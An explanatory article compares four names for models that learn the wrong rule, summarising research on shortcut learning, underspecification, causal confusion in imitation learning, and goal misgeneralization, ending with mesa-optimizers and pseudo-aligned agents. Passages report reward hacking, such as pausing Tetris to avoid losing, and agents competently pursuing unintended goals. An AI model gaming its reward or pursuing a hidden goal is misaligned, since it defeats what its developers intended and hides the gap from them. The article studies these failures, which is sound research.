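# Goal misgeneralization, shortcut learning, underspecification and causal confusion: one phenomenon or four?

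## Why a model can pass training with the wrong rule

A machine learning model can score well throughout training and then fail in new conditions, because the rule it learned matched the intended one only under the training conditions. Researchers have several names for this kind of failure. Those studying machines that learn by imitation began calling it causal confusion in 2019. Papers on image and language models added the terms shortcut learning and underspecification in 2020. In 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue unintended goals, settled on goal misgeneralization for one form of it. It is still an open question whether the four names describe one phenomenon or several.

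### Training data and held-out data

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer collects examples with their right answers, and an algorithm changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the model's error on those examples. No one writes the rule the model follows, so the developer gets whatever rule the final parameters implement.

A low error on the training examples proves little, since a model with enough parameters could memorise the answers. Developers therefore split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, called the held-out data. A model that only memorised the training answers does badly on the held-out data. Because the split is random, both parts have the same source and make-up. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

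The held-out test catches memorising, but it doesn't catch every wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, only some of those also do well on i.i.d. held-out data, and some of those still fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. Such data are called out of distribution, and the change is called a distribution shift. If a developer tests only on i.i.d. data, a rule that would still work after the shift can get exactly the same score as one that would not.

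### Wolves, huskies and snow

Suppose someone wants a program that tells wolves from huskies (the numbers in this example are invented). The training data are 100 photographs of wolves, all standing in snow, and 100 of huskies, none in snow. The held-out data are 25 more photographs of each animal from the same collection, with the same pattern. Two rules fit all the photographs. One answers "wolf" when the animal is a wolf (assume for now that this rule never mistakes one animal for the other). The other answers "wolf" when there is snow on the ground.

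The program then classifies 100 photographs from elsewhere. Fifty show wolves, 10 of them in snow, and 50 show huskies, 30 of them in snow.

| Photographs (invented) | Right answers, animal rule | Right answers, snow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Held-out, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New, 100 | 100 | 30 |

On the new photographs, the snow rule correctly classifies the 10 wolves in snow and the 20 huskies on bare ground but misclassifies the other 70. Its accuracy is 30%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

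The first 250 photographs fit both rules equally well. Even 200,000 photographs from the same collection would not separate the rules if every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The link between snow and wolves is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not in general. A photograph of a husky in snow or a wolf out of it would separate the rules. If 10 of the 100 training huskies stood in snow, the snow rule would get only 190 of the 200 training photographs right. Those errors would push training somewhat away from the snow rule, but perhaps not enough. Most classifiers train on an error measure named cross-entropy, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

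The wrong rule can also score higher than the right one. If a few of the animals in the original 200 photographs are so far from the camera that even the best animal rule gets only 195 right, the snow rule still gets all 200. A developer who picks the model with the best held-out score will then tend to pick the snow rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this conflict between good scores and the right rule from a tie, in which the right rule scores as well as any other but the training setup has no way of picking it out.

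*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes the real classifier behind the wolf and husky example. The researchers deliberately hand-picked its 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour or pose. To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed 10 of its predictions to graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course and knew what a spurious correlation was. The only two mistakes, a wolf without snow and a husky with it, were clues to the rule. In this small sample of 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. After the researchers showed which parts of a picture had produced each prediction, 3 still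 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

### What decides between two rules that both fit

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training as a search through a family of functions $f_\theta$, one for each setting $\theta$ of the parameters, for a function that scores well on the training data. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. This condition is easy to meet, because the two settings don't have to score equally well and a large network has a great many settings that score well. In the wolf example, $\theta_1$ might implement the animal rule and $\theta_2$ the snow rule. According to the paper, which one training finds depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects, such as the parameters' random starting values.

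Inductive bias is the tendency of a model and its training method to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the network's architecture, the training data, the error measure and the optimisation algorithm, and they show the effect of architecture in a small experiment. They trained a fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network used position where a person would use shape, and its accuracy fell to chance once the positions no longer matched the training pattern. Position is easy for a fully connected network to use because each pixel has its own separate connections. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the picture, which would have ruled this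 shortcut out. But convolutional designs have preferences of their own. Standard image networks rely heavily on texture, and they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

Chance accounts for the rest, which can be a lot. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a widely used language model, on the same dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, the copies' accuracies ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs of sentences in which the subject and object had changed places, they ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. A copy that scores 0.0% must be applying some rule quite consistently rather than guessing, and the standard test did not reveal that its rule differed from that of a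 copy at 66%. D'Amour and colleagues report something similar for other kinds of model. Training runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, can end in different shortcuts. So if two teams trained the same network on the same 200 photographs, one might get a snow detector and the other might not.

### Rules that choose actions

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per photograph, some systems take a sequence of actions, such as driving a car or moving a character through a game. The rule such an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes is called its policy, and there are two common ways to train one. In imitation learning, the developer records an expert and trains the policy to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw. Each recorded moment is a labelled example, as each photograph was. In reinforcement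 learning, the developer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy towards behaviour that collects more reward, without being given the right action.

The ambiguity in the wolf photographs also arises in both of these. In Shah and colleagues' general form, the inputs are situations and the outputs are actions. In the video game used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Going right is a proxy, meaning that it matches the intended objective in training but may not match it later.

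Unlike an image classifier, an agent affects what it observes next, so a distribution shift can arise with no change in the outside world. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) stresses that an imitator learns from situations the expert's choices produced but, once it is driving, meets situations its own choices produce. A wrong rule can also look purposeful over many steps. A classifier that labels a husky "wolf" has only made a labelling error, but an agent that runs past the coin and clears every obstacle on its way to the far wall seems to be pursuing a goal. Much of the case for giving goal misgeneralization its own name rests on that impression.

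### Four names and three tests

Causal confusion occurs when an imitator or agent relies on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a driving program that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is already on. Shortcut learning, as Geirhos and colleagues use the term, is learning rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder or changed conditions. Underspecification, the concern of D'Amour and colleagues, occurs when a training setup can return many models that are equally good on held-out data but differ elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues use the term, is an out-of-distribution failure in which a system stays competent but its behaviour serves a goal other than the intended one.

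Geirhos and colleagues list older terms for the same problem, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, and researchers are still coining new ones. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) introduces "Reward Entrenchment" for cases where a language model earns reward for right answers that it reached by faulty causal reasoning. The reward strengthens the faulty reasoning until a distribution shift exposes it.

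Some of the names are synonyms. Langosco and colleagues first used "objective robustness failure" and changed to "goal misgeneralization" partly to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. Terms from different fields match less closely. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) defines shortcut learning as using spurious correlations in place of causal relationships, for instance when a robot's actions come to depend on a background texture that always accompanied the object it had to pick up. Someone who had read only de Haan and colleagues would probably call that causal confusion.

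One term can also cover a subset of the cases another covers. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a "strict subset" of generalization failures because it excludes cases in which a model breaks down or acts at random. This does not establish whether every case of goal misgeneralization is also a case of shortcut learning.

The names may instead describe different parts of a single incident. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses them roughly this way. In its account, a finite sample of data leaves the learning problem underspecified, a bias towards simplicity leads the network to shortcuts, and some inputs then trigger misgeneralization. On this reading, the wolf dataset leaves the problem underspecified, the snow rule is a shortcut, and the wrong answer about a husky in snow is misgeneralization.

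Papers from 2026 still differ on how closely these problems are related. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that the more conspicuous features of objects, such as shape, guided their maze-playing agents' choices in new mazes, and they draw a parallel with earlier findings on shortcuts and causal confusion. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) instead class shortcut learning as a failure of capability, and they contrast such failures with highly capable behaviour that goes against what the developer intended.

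Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "a natural category" with its own causes and problems. That distinction needs testing, and if it is real, it must have observable consequences.

One way to show that goal misgeneralization is distinct would be to find a failure that fits its definition but involves no shortcut, causal confusion or underspecified training setup. If every example also falls under the older names, the newer one is at most a label for a subset of those failures, and the boundary of that subset needs to be clear. The snow classifier is hard to classify because it clearly uses a shortcut, but whether it also pursues the wrong goal depends on what counts as a goal.

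The name "goal misgeneralization" can also be tested by the predictions it leads to. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a possible example, which is that an agent with a better model of its world for planning may do more harm if its goal is wrong, because it pursues that goal more competently. The word "shortcut" wouldn't lead anyone to expect this. The name passes the test if such predictions hold up and would have been harder to make with the older vocabulary.

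The remaining test is whether the same remedy works for both kinds of failure. Photographs of huskies in snow would help the classifier, and levels with the coin in other places might help the game-playing agent. If more varied training data is enough for both, the separate name makes no practical difference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that steps which normally improve generalization may be useless or even harmful against goal misgeneralization. To support that claim, someone would have to find a remedy that works on one kind of failure but not the other.

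## Causal confusion, shortcut learning and underspecification get their names, 2019 to 2020

All three of those tests compare goal misgeneralization with the older names, so the exact meanings of those names matter. The papers behind them appeared between May 2019 and November 2020 and deal with imitation learning, deep learning in general, and the reliability of models in practical use. All of them describe models that pass a held-out test and fail afterwards, but they identify different causes. In causal confusion, a policy relies on an effect as if it were a cause. In shortcut learning, a network learns the wrong rule, and in underspecification, the training setup leaves to chance which rule the model learns.

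### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues explain causal confusion by imagining two networks of identical design that learn to drive by imitating a human. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the human's actions well on the recorded drives, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the other network learns to brake only when the light is on. It never starts braking on the road, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

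For example, suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver brakes ten times, for 20 moments each time. The light in each picture shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on starts and stops each braking one moment late. That makes 20 mistakes in 1,000, so the policy is right 98% of the time without being able to recognise a pedestrian. On the road, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light stays off.

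"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" mostly uses the term "causal misidentification" in its text. De Haan and colleagues define this as the failure of an imitating policy that misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. The imitator observes variables $X^t_1, \dots, X^t_n$ at time $t$, some of which influence the expert's action $A^t$, while the others are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, affect both kinds of variable, so a nuisance variable can correlate with the expert's action without influencing it. The correlation also holds in held-out recordings, because the expert produced those too, but it breaks when the imitator's own actions start to produce $Z^t$.

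A policy that relied only on the true causes would not have this problem. De Haan and colleagues say the policy must get $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$ right, which is how the expert would act if someone set the variables by hand instead of only observing them. If someone switched on the brake light by hand, a human driver would not brake. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that gets all such cases right must have the correct causal graph, which shows which variables influence the action.

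Extra input can make an imitator worse by giving it another way to predict the expert's actions that works only while the expert is in control. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the symptom as low error in predicting recorded actions but poor performance once the policy acts for itself. Later researchers also applied the term "causal confusion" to learned reward functions.

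### More information, worse performance

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard tasks: MountainCar, where a car must get up a steep hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained expert agents by reinforcement learning, then trained two imitators of the same design on the same demonstrations from these experts. One imitator also saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number among the observations or as a symbol on the game screen. The other saw random noise instead of the number, or the screen without the symbol.

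Both imitators had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The imitator that did not receive the previous action as input came close to the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The imitator that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the previous action had lower held-out error than the other but earned less reward when it played.

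The researchers had added the nuisance variable to these tasks themselves. For evidence from a more natural setting, they reprint results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only some of the policies received the car's past positions as input.

| Driving policies in Grand Theft Auto V | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
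| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings, but it seems weaker than the evidence from the games. The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap. The better held-out score makes ordinary memorising an unlikely explanation, but the comparison does not show which part of the history the policy relied on.

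*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the earlier demonstrations used simplified environments with a nuisance variable explicitly added. It focuses on a case where the nuisance variable is already present. The imitator sees a history of observations, and the nuisance variable is the previous action. The paper calls this the copycat problem.

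### Finding the causes by trying them out

De Haan and colleagues found that the usual statistical test could not identify the true causes from the demonstrations alone. The test checks whether a variable still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous observation and action are known. They tried it on MountainCar, where two of the three variables were real causes and the third was the planted one. On their own, the three variables shared 0.377, 0.707 and 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action. Given the previous observation and action, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, which would mean that none of the three is a cause. The test fails because the previous observation and action completely determine the car's current state, so the current state cannot add any information. The researchers concluded that finding the true causes requires intervention.

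With $n$ variables, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ candidate graphs. Hopper has 14 variables, which gives 16,384 graphs. For Pong, the researchers first trained a separate network to compress each screen into 30 numbers, and 30 variables give more than a billion graphs.

Their method trains a single network for all the candidate graphs. For each training example, it draws a random list $G$ of ones and zeros, with an entry for each variable, and blanks out the variables marked zero. The network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining variables and the list. After training, supplying a candidate graph's list to the network gives the policy for that graph.

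The method then tests the policies in one of two ways. In the first, it draws a list, runs its policy for an episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear regression of reward on the entries of the lists tried so far, which gives each variable a weight $w_i$, and draws the next list $G$ with probability proportional to $\exp\langle w, G\rangle$. Variables associated with high reward therefore appear more often. This takes only $n$ weights rather than a score for every possible list, and the method ends by keeping the most probable list. In the second, an expert says what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, and the regression uses each policy's error on those answers instead of reward.

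On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for tens of episodes brought the reward close to that of the imitator without the planted variable, and the method identified the true causes. On Pong and UpNDown, the method matched an imitator that had the same compressed screens without the planted symbol, and it also improved the result on Enduro. Asking the expert helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

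In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the imitator practises in the environment until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper, but the planted variable made no significant difference to it. This fits the diagnosis, since a learner that practises in the environment sees the situations its own actions produce.

The repair requires a way to act in the environment or question an expert, which recordings alone don't provide, and a set of variables that separates causes from nuisances. Both are hard to get outside such tasks. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's three variables, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. They say they validated the solution only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

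### Shortcuts among the rules that pass

Geirhos and colleagues' paper is much broader. It is a perspective article that mostly gathers other people's findings and argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of a single underlying problem. Its central idea is to sort decision rules by the tests they pass, which it illustrates with the pictures of stars and moons.

Answering "star" whenever the picture has a white pixel fails even on the training pictures, because both shapes have white pixels. At least three rules do well on the held-out pictures. A network could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, which differs because the moons are smaller. Only the intended rule, shape, still works when the positions and sizes change.

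The rules based on position or white pixels are shortcuts, and whether anyone notices them depends on the test. A test that varies the sizes of the shapes exposes a rule that counts pixels but not one based on position. People also choose the intended solution, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, so someone who wanted a position detector could call shape the shortcut. The researchers' network had only the training pictures, which didn't indicate which rule they preferred.

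Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. One is a pattern in the data that a network can exploit, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. Networks that rely on the grass fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans did well at several hospitals but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. The other source is the way networks combine features. A network trained to separate classes can use any feature that suffices, so one that identifies cats by texture never has to learn how texture and shape go together.

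Networks make some of the resulting errors with great confidence. For example, standard image networks label certain abstract patterns as guitars, apparently because they learned to detect something like curves or strings. Geirhos and colleagues say that such a network does learn and generalize, but in a direction nobody intended. Alignment researchers later described something similar in agents that keep their skills under new conditions but use them for the wrong purpose.

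### Agents, rats and students

Geirhos and colleagues discuss agents only briefly. Their first example is an algorithm that was supposed to play Tetris but learned to pause the game to avoid losing. They class this with reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward function. Their other example is the gap between simulation and reality in robotics, where a policy adapts to details of the simulator that are missing from the real world. They report that varying colours, sizes, textures and lighting in the simulator helps a lot.

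The two examples are different kinds of failure. A robot that fails outside its simulator fits the definition of a shortcut, because it does well in training and badly after the conditions change. Pausing Tetris is a failure even under the original conditions, because the algorithm does what a badly chosen reward encourages. Alignment researchers call this specification gaming and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, where the reward can be right and the learned behaviour still goes wrong later. The word "shortcut", applied to agents, therefore covers both kinds of failure.

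The article also describes shortcuts in animals. Rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision at best. They turned out to be smelling the different paints on the walls, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. This is an anecdote from a personal communication to one of the researchers in the early 1990s, not a published experiment, but comparative psychologists know the general pattern as unintended cue learning. A similar pattern in education is called surface learning. On a multiple-choice exam, a student who has memorised a chapter can beat one who understood it.

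Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1903 that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. They argue that one should never credit a model with a high-level ability, such as recognising objects or understanding language, if shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. The same caution would apply to claiming that an agent has a goal if a simple response to a cue explains its behaviour equally well.

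### Copies that differ only by chance

If the data alone forced a network into a particular shortcut, training the same network twice should produce the same defect twice. D'Amour and colleagues use underspecification to explain why it often doesn't. Their definition is about the whole pipeline, meaning the type of model, the training data, the training method and the held-out check. For a predictor $f$, its risk is

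$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

which is its average error, measured by $\ell$, on data drawn from the training distribution $P$. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar, near-optimal risk. They call the set of these predictors $\mathcal{F}^*$. This is harmless as long as all the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ also behave alike on other data.

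One of their examples is a simple simulated epidemic, which involves no neural network or spurious feature. In the standard model of an epidemic, $\beta$ is the rate at which the disease spreads and $D$ is the average length of an infection. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, the invented values $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ days and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ days both give growth of 0.2 a day.

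The two pairs fit the early data equally well, but they lead to very different epidemics. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is $1 - (1 + \ln R)/R$, where $R = \beta D$. That is about 30% for the first pair, with $R = 3$, and about 4.5% for the second, with $R = 1.4$. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$ used in the fitting procedure.

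For larger models, they trained many copies that differed only in the random seed and checked that the copies scored about the same on held-out data. They then gave the copies stress tests, each designed to probe a particular property. A stress test might compare a model's accuracy across groups of patients, change the test data in a specific way, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes.

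In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The stress tests included corrupted versions of the ImageNet test pictures and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard held-out pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 |
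| Pixelated pictures | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Pictures with altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pictures with altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies' scores varied 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on the standard test, and a copy's standard score did not reliably predict its score on pixelated pictures. Copies with similar accuracy could also make different mistakes. On average, two copies disagreed on about 16% of the standard pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

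Pixelation lowered the copies' accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, while the choice of seed changed the result by only a few points. D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between copies as the mark of underspecification and a uniform drop as the more familiar kind of failure. By that measure, most of the loss in this experiment was of the familiar kind. Some of the loss must also come from the pictures, since heavy pixelation removes information.

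However, a uniform drop doesn't rule out underspecification. All 50 copies had the same architecture and training data, so a strong inductive bias could lead them all to the same bad rule even though better rules with equal scores exist. D'Amour and colleagues similarly say that their method underestimates the problem because changing the seed explores only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$. The experiment is convincing evidence that underspecification occurs, but much weaker evidence about what share of failures in practical use it explains.

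The other result concerns the language model BERT. The researchers trained it from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to a task in which it scores how similar two sentences are. The scores of all 100 resulting models correlated well with human judgements (0.87 to 0.90). To look for a gender shortcut, the researchers compared the scores each model gave "a doctor is walking" when paired with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then checked how closely the difference between the two scores followed the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

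That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 on that task across different model designs, so changing the seed shifted the correlation about as much as changing the design. Accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the gender correlation, with a rank correlation of 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on the second.

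### Whether underspecification includes spurious features

D'Amour and colleagues call it a structural failure when a model needs a spurious feature to get the best held-out score. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. A doctor's judgement may use information that isn't in the photograph, so the ink improves predictions on such data, but there will be no ink when the network has to make the diagnosis.

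In an underspecified case, different models tie on the held-out score. Spurious features can contribute to either kind of failure, and the difference is whether relying on them improves that score. The gender correlations in BERT are spurious, and D'Amour and colleagues attribute them to underspecification because models could do the task well without relying on them much.

They found a similar pattern in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered, and how strongly varied with the random seed and a detail of the architecture. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time information did just as well on the standard test.

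D'Amour and colleagues agree with much of what Geirhos and colleagues say about shortcuts, but they use "underspecification" to describe the pipeline that produces a model, whereas a shortcut is a rule that the model has learned. An underspecified pipeline can still return a good model by luck. The ink marks are a shortcut that the data favoured outright, while the two epidemic forecasts come from an underspecified problem with no shortcut.

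Causal confusion is narrower in one respect, because the term applies only where there is a question about what causes what. A network that recognises a cat by its texture is using a real property of cats, and Geirhos and colleagues fault it for ignoring the others. It would be odd to say that the network had mistaken an effect for a cause.

### When the proxy always matches and when it only usually does

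How often the proxy and the intended feature agree in training helps distinguish these failures. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) varied this agreement in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, which studies models that predict a video's sound. In their artificial data, an event $e$, such as an impact, and the scene $s$ together determine the sound. The appearance $n$ of the objects has no effect on the sound, but it is correlated with the event in training.

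Suppose that in training each event always has its own appearance, so that $n = \pi(e)$ with $\pi$ one-to-one. Let $\mu(e, s)$ be the correct sound. A model could use the event directly and output $\mu(e, s)$, or it could infer the event from its appearance and output $\mu(\pi^{-1}(n), s)$. Since $\pi^{-1}(n) = e$ on every training example, the two rules give identical outputs. If appearance later becomes independent of the event, the second rule outputs the sound of some other event $e'$, and its extra error is the average of $\lVert \mu(e', s) - \mu(e, s)\rVert^2$.

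Xu and colleagues then trained an ordinary network on data with eight events, varying the strength of the link between event and appearance. At a strength of 0.95, for example, the appearance matches the event in 95% of cases and is random in the other 5%.

| Strength of the link in training | Error on data like the training data | Error once appearance is independent of the event |
|---|---|---|
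| 0.50 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| 0.80 | 0.0012 | 0.0017 |
| 0.95 | 0.0011 | 0.0026 |
| 1.00 | 0.0010 | 0.1816 |

At 0.95, the proxy gave the wrong answer in only about 4% of the training examples, since a random appearance matches the event one time in eight. Those exceptions were enough for the network to learn mostly the right rule. Its error after the shift was more than double its ordinary error, so it probably relied on appearance a little. Without any exceptions, the error after the shift was 70 times as large as at 0.95, while the ordinary error hardly changed.

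These results come from small networks and synthetic data, so the sharp jump near 1 may not carry over to large models. Xu and colleagues could not isolate a shortcut in MMAudio, an existing system that generates sound for videos. Turning the videos grey changed the type of sound in 62% of cases, but random noise of the same strength changed it in 60%.

It also matters which events have exceptions. In another experiment, the link was perfect for half of the events and absent for the rest. After the shift, the error was 0.0488 on the first half and 0.0012 on the second. So even if appearance matches the event only some of the time across a dataset, the two rules can still fit some kinds of event equally well.

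When the shortcut and the intended cue match perfectly in training, only inductive bias and chance decide which one a network learns, and the bias can favour the intended cue. Xu and colleagues found that a network takes the shortcut only when the intended cue is harder to read. When that cue was hard to read, the shift multiplied the network's error by 263, and as they made it easier, the factor fell to 2.7. In a test with moving handwritten digits, a network trained in the usual way got 21% right after the shift when the motion was hard to read and almost everything right when it was easy.

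If the match is imperfect and the intended rule fits the training data better, a network that still learns the proxy does so because of its inductive bias, in the broad sense that includes its error measure and the way training searches for a solution. Collecting more examples of the same kind may help here, although Geirhos and colleagues warn that shortcut opportunities don't simply disappear as datasets grow.

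But a model can also learn an imperfect proxy because it improves the score. The ink marks did, and the proxies in causal confusion often do too. In the braking example, with its invented numbers, copying the light is right 98% of the time, which could easily beat a network that has to recognise pedestrians in a blurry picture. In Pong, the imitator that saw its expert's previous action had a lower held-out error than the one that didn't, and the driving policy with a history had a lower held-out error than the one without. Inductive bias is not to blame in these cases, because the wrong policy had the better held-out score and a better search for the best-scoring rule would not have helped.

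One rough check is to remove the suspected proxy, train again and compare the held-out scores. The kidney model did just as well without the time information, which suggests a tie between models that use the proxy and models that don't. The driving policies predicted the demonstrations less well without the history but drove better, which suggests a conflict between the score and the task. The check requires knowing what the proxy is, and the result is hard to interpret if the removed input also contained something useful, as a driving history surely does.

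The coin game is a simpler case, because going right and going to the coin coincided in every training level. Under D'Amour and colleagues' definition, the setup was underspecified if training could have produced either rule.

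## Goal misgeneralization in game-playing agents, 2019 to 2022

Alignment researchers worried that a future system might plan towards a goal different from the one its developer rewarded in training, and that the difference might stay hidden until conditions changed. They had discussed this publicly since at least 2016, often by comparing training with human evolution. In 2021, researchers used the coin game to try to produce the failure in a working agent.

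### Evolution and learned optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings, but the trained network usually isn't one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer either, because its designer did the searching.

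A network could still learn to search, for example by predicting where several plans would lead and choosing the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word for "below", because it sits one level below the algorithm that trained it. The training algorithm's criterion, such as reward, is the base objective, and the criterion the network searches by is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective. Training affects it only through the network's behaviour:

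$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \quad \text{where } \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy of the network with parameters $\theta$. Training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on $O_{\text{base}}$ and never compares $O_{\text{mesa}}$ with $O_{\text{base}}$. Two networks that behave the same way in training therefore score equally well, even if their mesa-objectives differ. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective agree with the base objective, while outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective agree with what the programmers want.

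Hubinger and colleagues' main illustration is evolution, which favours organisms by inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well their genes spread. Unlike plants, which follow fixed heuristics, people plan for things like food and company, which went along with reproduction in the conditions early humans lived in. Someone who decides not to have children may be pursuing their own goals very competently while doing badly by evolution's criterion. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist.

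They also tried to work out when training would produce a network that searches. Suppose an environment contains $N$ situations, each needing a completely different policy, and training has a total effort $P$ to spend. Building a network that can do $x$ units of search for itself costs $f(x)$, and training spreads the rest of its effort over all the situations. Each situation then receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

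Suppose, for illustration, that the total budget of effort is $P = 1{,}000$ and that giving a network $x$ units of search uses $f(x) = 10x$ of it. With 5 situations, a network that does no search receives 200 units of effort per situation, while one that does 100 units of search, which uses the whole budget, receives 100. With 50 situations, the figures are 20 and 100. Varied environments therefore favour networks that search, although Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They gave no example of a network that had become a mesa-optimizer in ordinary training, and they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

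Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a wrong goal with a maze in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might reliably go to either the doors or the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, its skill at getting through mazes has carried over but the intended goal has not, and Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned.

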